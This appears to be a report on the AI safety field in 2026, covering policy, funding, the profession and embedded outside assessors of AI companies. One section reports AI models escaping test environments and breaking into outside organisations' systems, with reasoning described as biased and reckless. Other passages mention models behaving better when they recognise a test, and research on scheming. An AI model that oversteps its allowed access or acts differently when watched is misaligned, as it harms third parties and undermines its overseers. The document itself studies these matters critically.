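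At the end of September Trump said that the government would officially rename AI "superintelligence". Asked about regulation, he said there should be "tremendous self-regulation", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a tiny center with no permanent leader that no longer published its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The US government has adopted a word that Bostrom made famous as the name of a danger, while giving its own safety specialists less freedom to speak.

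### When models left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs, and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' real systems. It later found a fourth, from January. All four happened during security exercises in which the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In August the British institute reported an incident from its own testing.

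Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with clearer signs that the targets were real and had examined the models' internal activity. They judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models themselves had acted in ways their developers did not want. They identified "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and "recklessness", in which it pursues a task even when this could do harm. They found that the models had not tried to conceal anything and had no goals beyond the exercises, but admitted that their tests before release had not led them to expect misalignment this severe.

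A company's assessment of its own product deserves caution, though this one made the product look worse than the company's first account did. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of beating OpenAI by three break-ins to one. The suspicion that Anthropic was boasting fits the July announcement better than the September one.

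A more serious objection concerns who should handle such incidents. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, argues that these were mainly failures of containment and that the established principles of computer security still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but says a model should also behave well when isolation fails. This is a dispute over jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, meaning which profession gets to handle a problem. A company needs a security engineer to fix a badly sealed test environment, but if the model is reckless, the company also needs someone who studies how training produces recklessness.

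Anthropic's first changes drew on both kinds of expertise. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pausing external security tests of unreleased models and building a monitor to stop a model that tries to leave its test environment. The company also asked external testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to specify what the model must not touch. Its researchers continued to look for training tasks that reward cheating, which they suspect contributed to the behaviour.

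The European Commission could go further because the AI Act already had rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had added them after ChatGPT appeared, and independent experts, including Bengio, had helped write a code of practice for complying with them. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, three days after Anthropic's first disclosure. In October the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information because it had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

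*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents during testing.

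The incidents have changed companies' practices and given European officials a first case to consider. They have not led to compulsory testing in Britain or the United States, or to a new organisation like those created after Three Mile Island and the Morris worm. They may have helped the British institute get its extra £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to concern about the incidents, but ministers also gave other reasons, including biological threats.

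### Worried voters

Americans were uneasy about AI well before the summer. In February 2026, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported 64 percent and 8 percent. The two polls are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the incidents changed many minds. Most Democrats (71 percent) and Republicans (66 percent) also thought AI was advancing too quickly in a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June.

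Some of this worry is about extinction. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure includes both people who are deeply afraid and people who only agreed, when asked, that the idea was worrying.

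In the United States, public concern has not given government researchers more authority. Their centre stopped publishing in the same year that about two-thirds of adults said AI was moving too fast. Such polls do not show whether people would change their vote over AI, and a politician can respond to general unease without funding particular experts. Many worried voters may not want a stronger federal centre. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. The British institute instead gained influence through ministers who had come to rely on its advice.

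### The case against waiting for a disaster

Catalytic events have most helped specialists who already had people, a method and proposals. By 2026 AI safety had people in companies and government, and its proposals for incident reporting and outside testing were ready for Burnham to take up. Its method was the weakest of the three. Reactor analysts had WASH-1400 to point to in 1979. AI researchers can measure many abilities, but Anthropic's staff say that building tests that reliably show how a model will behave in use is still an open problem, so an official who wanted to require such a test would have trouble choosing one.

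Someone also has to notice the event. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and about seven months passed before it found the January incident. Mandatory reporting would let researchers learn from small accidents that companies might otherwise miss or keep to themselves.

Preparing proposals and waiting for an accident large enough to get them adopted is a risky strategy for AI safety. The Morris worm and Three Mile Island did limited harm, so people had time to correct their mistakes. Bostrom's central worry is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from correcting them. Even a smaller disaster could do enormous harm if it involved a pathogen, and governments might then write rules for that one danger and neglect others, much as American officials concentrated on hacking after Mythos.

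Early warnings can also damage researchers' credibility. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics cited the episode for years as a false alarm. Even a well-founded warning can look like a false alarm. If the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 5 percent, the median estimate in the surveys of AI researchers, then 19 times out of 20 it will not happen, and many people will conclude that the researchers exaggerated.

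The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA kept their credibility even though the harm they feared never occurred, and regulators relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. AI safety researchers could prepare for similar changes by saying in advance what evidence would persuade them to drop a precaution. This is harder for them because a good safety record with one AI model is only weak evidence about a more capable successor, whereas *E. coli* K-12, the bacterial strain used in many recombinant DNA experiments, stayed much the same from year to year.

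## Who has paid for AI safety research

Private donors had been paying for AI safety research for years before governments began hiring people to test AI models in 2023. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field spent only $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI relied largely on donations from individuals, including the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

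By the same estimate, spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016. The figures cover only groups that explicitly worked on the dangers of superintelligence, so they leave out computer scientists who had other reasons for studying how to check and control software. Some of the growth came from people changing employers. The estimate counts each company researcher at about $300,000 a year, so someone who left a poorly paid job at a non-profit for OpenAI could add roughly ten times as much to the total without doing any more research.

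### Foundations

Elon Musk pledged $10 million in January 2015 and gave the Future of Life Institute's open letter as the reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, according to the institute's report, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The letter's eminent signatories therefore seem to have helped attract money, though Musk was already worried about AI and might have given something anyway.

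The money reached researchers slowly. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million over up to three years. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* records that $1,186,000 of this came from another donor, Open Philanthropy. The institute kept $4 million of Musk's pledge for later. AI Impacts assumed that the teams spent nothing in 2015 and 37 percent of their grants, or about $2.6 million, in 2016. Pledges, grants and spending can differ this much in any year, so readers need to know which one a figure describes.

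Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, soon became the field's main donor. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant came to about $10 million a year, roughly what AI Impacts had expected the entire field to spend in 2017.

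For a few months in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's Future Fund was a second donor on this scale. By that summer it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Perhaps a quarter of the money was for AI safety.

Coefficient's giving has since grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and field-building. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its staff had not planned on this growth, and in March the chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. The committed money will take time to spend. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks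 AI progress, covers three years.

### Companies and governments

AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety research. Multiplying guesses about team sizes by likely salaries and overheads gives a combined total of about $32 million (range $19 million to $54 million) in 2023 for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture. The teams have grown a good deal since then.

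More is known about what companies give to outsiders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, describes a fund of just over $10 million that the leading companies started in 2023 and now seem to be winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, may give $250 million in 2026. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of recipients.

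Governments began funding AI safety research late and often shared the cost with private funders. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, worth over £27 million, combines public money with contributions from foundations and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

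| Year | Amount | What the figure covers | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the whole field | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending by the whole field | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | about $7 million | Future of Life Institute grants, for up to three years | Kumar |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending by the whole field | AI Impacts |
| 2022 | about $132 million | FTX grants and investments, all causes | Future Fund |
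| 2023 | £100 million | Taskforce that became the British institute | British government |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient's commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Giving by eight funders, including Coefficient | Sum of Manifund's figures |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Coefficient's commitments, expected | Coefficient Giving |
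| 2026 | $250 million | OpenAI Foundation giving, expected | Manifund |

### What the grants bought

Much of the early money went to training people. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme some Stanford students were running as a side project. The programme grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants.

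MATS reports that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. This is the most concrete result any of these funders cites for a training programme, but the figure has no comparison group. People who apply to MATS already want to work in the field, and MATS picks the most promising. If 80 of every 100 fellows ended up in AI safety, but so did 60 of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place, the programme would have added about 20 researchers per 100 fellows, and fewer if some of them took jobs that other qualified people would have filled. MATS rejects enough applicants for someone to make this comparison, much as Jacob and Lefgren did with scientists who narrowly missed NIH grants.

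The grants have also paid for:

- **University centres.** In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley about $11 million over five years.
- **Courses and career changes.** BlueDot Impact has taught more than 4,500 people online. By November 2026 it had also made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity.
- **Prizes.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Tallinn, is offering $5 million to $20 million for getting AI companies to inspect one another's security before they release new models.
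- **Tests of AI models.** Percy Liang's group at Stanford built Cybench, a set of hacking problems that governments' AI institutes have adopted.

Cybench is better evidence of a useful grant than most, because people who had not paid for it chose to use it. Funders more often point to how much their grantees have grown. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $143,000 grant that started the research group Timaeus in 2023 as a success. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient. This shows that a second funder agreed with the first, but the two funders belong to the same community, and the research will take years to judge.

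### How much depends on one donor

Manifund's Trace database lists more than 800 funders of AI safety, most of them tiny. Its bulletin reports 2025 totals for eight funders, which together gave about $566 million. Coefficient gave $409 million of that, or 72 percent. The $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, which would make its share 69 percent. Both percentages are approximate because some donors pass money through one another and several totals are guesses, but Coefficient clearly provided about 70 percent of the eight funders' total.

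By this measure AI safety was not a self-sustaining field in 2025. The seven funders other than Coefficient provided about $157 million, less than Coefficient alone had committed the year before. If Manifund's forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share will fall to about 54 percent. But that share understates the field's dependence on Moskovitz, who is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round that year.

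Depending on one donor can hurt a field even if the donor stays. Coefficient Giving's staff admit in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that they were slow to see that more capable AI models had made technical safety research more productive. They gave $46 million for such research in 2024, then $157 million in 2025 to catch up. A smaller fund had noticed the opportunity earlier but could not make up the difference. Good Ventures also declines to support some work that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, including that of some conservative groups working on AI policy. Coefficient gains influence by advising other donors, so it has a reason to call for more of them, but its admission of its own mistakes is fairly credible.

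### The collapse of FTX

AI safety lost the Future Fund within days, whereas Hewlett had planned its departure from cyber policy. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and many people who had received its money in the previous three months had to return it. Open Philanthropy was then poorly placed to replace the lost funding, because its capital had already shrunk as its donors' Facebook shares lost value. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky announced a pause of about a month on most new grants in AI safety and related areas, and warned that later applicants would have to meet a higher standard. Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it also invited recipients affected by FTX's collapse to apply, but did not guarantee them funding.

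AI safety survived the bankruptcy of FTX, and within three years it had far more money than before. It might not have recovered without ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 days after the bankruptcy and which drew new donors and governments to the subject just as the damage would have started to show. The field also still had its main donor, so nobody has seen what would happen if that donor left.

### Small sums beside the industry

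The eight funders gave $566 million to AI safety in 2025. The National Science Foundation's budget is about $9 billion a year, around 16 times as much. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together made capital investments of roughly $400 billion in 2025, about 700 times what the funders gave, and much of it went to data centres for AI. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $566 million in just over six days.

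Coefficient has also compared AI safety with climate change, which attracted $9 billion to $15 billion in philanthropy in 2023. It estimated that this was about 20 times the AI safety total for 2024, which would mean donors gave AI safety roughly $450 million to $750 million that year. The individual funders' records suggest a much lower total, so Coefficient was probably counting more kinds of work.

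These ratios show how small the field is, but not how much money it could use well. Coefficient says there are already more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of staff limits how fast it can give. It now approves many grants with only one signature besides the investigator's, and it agreed to give $10 million for an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. At that speed it will probably make more mistakes, which may be acceptable if very capable AI is only a few years away, as its staff increasingly expect.

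### Anthropic's promised billions

Much larger sums may soon come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a value of $112 billion, based on the price at which the company sold shares in November 2026. Even 1 percent of that would be about twice what the eight funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

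Nobody outside the company knows where the money will go, and the founders may not have decided. Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the recipients, amounts and dates open. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. When Dario Amodei outlined the pledge in a January essay, he argued for giving because wealth was becoming too concentrated, which suggests that some of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Sataua adds that a founder who gives away 98 percent of these shares can still help control the company.

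Anthropic employees have pledged shares worth perhaps $23 billion, and the company has promised to add more than twice that in matching gifts. Most of these employees cannot transfer their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. Safety research will mostly stay inside the company because it also has commercial value, according to Anthropic.

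### The problem of independence

AI companies employ many safety researchers and decide who may study their models closely. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position when it paid for studies of reactors it was also promoting.

Safety researchers still have good reasons to work inside a company. They can experiment on the most capable models months before anyone else sees them, use computing power that universities can't afford, and get flaws fixed before release. OpenAI could build its researchers' work on human preferences into ChatGPT, and Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching test records that outsiders did not have. An outside group that studies an older, weaker model may spend a year on a problem that the newest models no longer have. Some of Coefficient's own recruits consider safety work at a big AI company about as valuable as making grants, and the company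 may pay them millions of dollars a year.

The case against company funding is that an employer can decide what its staff study and publish, and staff who own shares lose money if their findings delay a product. The companies' influence may also affect which questions researchers study. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of notable events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical research rose to about 60 percent. It also finds that Anthropic now has more connections to other work than any other organisation. Companies need technical research more than philosophy, but researchers would probably have moved toward technical work anyway once there were powerful systems to experiment on.

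Philanthropy funds some of the researchers who can check AI companies from outside. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million in 2025. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such groups "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is plausible, since the public benefits from their work but nobody in particular has a reason to buy it. However, donors could not give Redwood access to OpenAI's systems, because that required OpenAI's agreement.

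TNW also points out that the next wave of donations will come largely from shares in the companies under scrutiny, so a fall in their share prices would cut the budget for scrutinizing them. TNW argues that this would happen just as the need for scrutiny grew, but that depends on why prices fell. If AI had turned out to be less capable than investors hoped, there might be less to worry about, but if a serious accident had frightened investors, funding would shrink when researchers needed it most.

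The older donors have ties to the industry as well. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and an organisation now called Macroscopic took part. All four also fund AI safety research. FTX later invested about $500 million in Anthropic, nearly four times what the Future Fund had given to all causes by summer 2022. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith. These ties don't show that any grant was improper, and people who were worried about AI early had an obvious reason to back a company that promised to be careful. But a researcher who wants to criticise Anthropic can turn to few large donors who have never had a stake in it.

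Donors can also pressure researchers for reasons unrelated to AI companies. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for a researcher whose public statements it found objectionable.

Some funders have adopted rules to protect their independence. Since October 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures have by default given any stake they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep Coefficient from profiting from the policies it funds people to propose. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, goes further and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. It still expected to raise about $100 million in 2026, from well over a dozen donors.

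## AI safety as a profession, and the dispute over its boundaries

Nobody keeps a register of the people paid to work on AI safety. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

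McAleese listed every organisation found through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff numbers from its website. For broader organisations, McAleese guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety. The technical list runs from Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, to researchers working alone. It gives Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI only 15, which look low for companies of their size. It also has at least one mistake, since a group called Apart Research appears twice.

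Readers found that the count leaves out academics who study safety in ordinary university departments but includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The revised data show over 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the 2022 version showed fewer than 50, so some of the apparent growth comes from finding people who were already in the field. The two headline figures for technical staff imply growth of 26 percent a year, while a curve fitted to the revised data gives 21 percent.

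Counting authors gives a much larger estimate of the field's size. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 people who had written about safety topics but not about AI ethics, which studies social effects such as unfairness and surveillance. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper.

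By any of these counts, the field is small compared with the industry. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI developers since 2010. Postings don't directly measure the number of workers, and many are for the same job at different times, but the gap is too wide for this to affect the comparison much.

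### Training without licences

Most newcomers train through short fellowships. Applications to the best-known one, MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, though some people complete more than one. That is roughly twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

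These numbers seem to contradict donors' complaint that they have more good projects than people. The most likely explanation is that fellowships produce junior researchers, while a new organisation also needs someone who can run it and someone who has supervised research before. If so, the shortage would ease more if past fellows gained a few years' experience than if another fellowship opened.

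Few universities offer a degree in AI safety. King's College London and Imperial College started a joint doctoral programme in safe and trusted AI in 2019, but most researchers still study computer science and learn about safety elsewhere. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Journals matter little because researchers post their papers online before journals can review them. Many also publish on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment for a living must win the trust of existing members to join the Forum, as newcomers did in the early network of computer incident responders.

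Older safety professions have ways to stop incompetent people from practising. An American engineer who approves the design of a public bridge needs a state licence and can lose it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators, and investors can sue an auditor who negligently approves false accounts. Anyone can claim to be an AI safety researcher, and no board can bar them from the field for bad work.

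The field also lacks an agreed measure of "safe enough". Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes inspiration from this target but thinks AI researchers cannot yet set such a number, because they have no long record of failures and the systems keep changing. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organisations should manage AI, but it does not set a maximum level of risk for a model. Exams would be easier to introduce than a risk threshold, but computer security has many certificates and no one has shown that they reduced break-ins.

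### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessment is the part of AI safety that most resembles an established occupation. Assessors used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, one of these assessors, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company months earlier, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which assessors cannot learn from the model alone. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

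In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to Anthropic, citing the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides the team's equipment and workspace and can require redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports.

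OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms for three of them, and the fourth, Transluce, published its own terms. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding it for good results.

| Assessor | Host | What it studies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
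| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
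| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests work | It cannot publish results about unreleased models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic soon used its power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

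Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of British MPs, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about these redactions. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore have to trust METR, much as the American public has to trust the reactor industry's private inspectors. But the public at least knows what METR concluded and that evidence is missing.

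OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce's staff can read models' unedited reasoning and records of earlier tests, but OpenAI approves which staff may come and decides whether they get anything more. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

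The agreements do give assessors some protection. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. It stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Goodfire's role is different, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

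*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that another of OpenAI's principles is to have time to fix problems before assessors publish. Security researchers often give software makers this time, which makes sense when criminals could exploit a flaw, but the delay is harder to justify when the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. In Gyges's view, METR also has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

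The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, so METR lacks what Abbott calls jurisdiction. The objection about friendships is also fair, but rules as strict as the accountants' would disqualify many of the people who now know enough to do the work. Assessors are starting to write their own rules. Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from an association of AI evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other industries and proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which assessors try to prove or disprove. For example, Apollo will check whether OpenAI's training gave models any incentive to undermine their developers' control. Unlike a general assurance that a model is safe, a claim this narrow can be disproved.

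### A close-knit community

The friendships that bother Gyges go back to how the field recruited its members. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups merged into one "epistemic community", which shares both its values and its ways of producing knowledge. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ahmed and colleagues looked at four activities that hold the community together:

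- **Forums and career advice** bring in students and direct them towards jobs.
- **Forecasting** gives members shared estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- **Research papers** turn the worry into technical problems, and often circulate on the same forums.
- **Prize competitions** pay people to work on questions that the community considers important.

Each activity supports the others. A student who reads an alarming forecast on a forum may ask the community's career advisers what to do, enter one of its competitions and later write papers for the same forum. Ahmed and colleagues worry that moral convictions and factual claims become hard to separate in this setting, just as politicians are starting to rely on the claims.

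When twenty members of one community give similar dates for superintelligence, they may be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people who had never met, because the members have read the same essays and argued with one another for years.

The magazine Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, describes some drawbacks of this closeness. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety "reinvent" existing methods because they pay too little attention to mainstream conferences. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language experiments of the 1970s, whose researchers read too much into what the animals did. They warn that a small, overlapping set of authors who already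 expect dangerous AI may make the same mistake. The criticism came partly from inside the field, since several members of Summerfield's team worked at Britain's AI Security Institute.

AI safety researchers reply, with good reason, that universities did not want them. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Universities also could not afford to train the largest models, and academic publishing was slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science has also become unreliable because overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots.

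This explains why the community built its own institutions better than it explains why it still relies on them. AI safety is now very popular with computer science students. Krueger wrote in 2023 that when he asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at mainstream conferences, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Universities are not responsible for that choice. Companies also don't always offer more freedom than universities. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, which discouraged people from starting some projects.

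### A code for safety research

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, on matters such as independent verification and accounting for uncertainty. Ordinary AI researchers try to show that a system can do something and report its average performance, while safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when an attacker or the system itself is trying to defeat the test. Rare failures matter most in safety research, so describing the 0.1 percent of cases in which a system fails is more informative than reporting a score of 99.9 percent.

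The code would make safety claims easier for outsiders to check, but it would not certify any model as safe. It would set four levels of disclosure for information that is dangerous or commercially secret. Journals, funders and laboratories could score papers against the code.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current research falls short. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainty in their findings, four reported worst-case results, and one met the test for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as about 28 percent. Navaie also coded all the papers alone and did not examine ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison. Independent verification is a hard test for new work, since other researchers can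 seldom replicate a result before it is published. A fairer test would be whether anyone had checked the paper two years after publication.

Navaie recognises that the code is voluntary and that a company that adopted it alone would reveal its weaknesses while its rivals hid theirs. Large donors to AI safety could make the code a condition of their grants, as the National Institutes of Health did with its recombinant DNA guidelines, but they cannot impose it on research that companies fund themselves.

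### One field or two

People who want standards for AI safety must first decide which work the standards cover. In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Research on bias, misinformation and privacy would count under this definition. They think the field should not be defined by catastrophes from future systems or treated as a branch of safety engineering.

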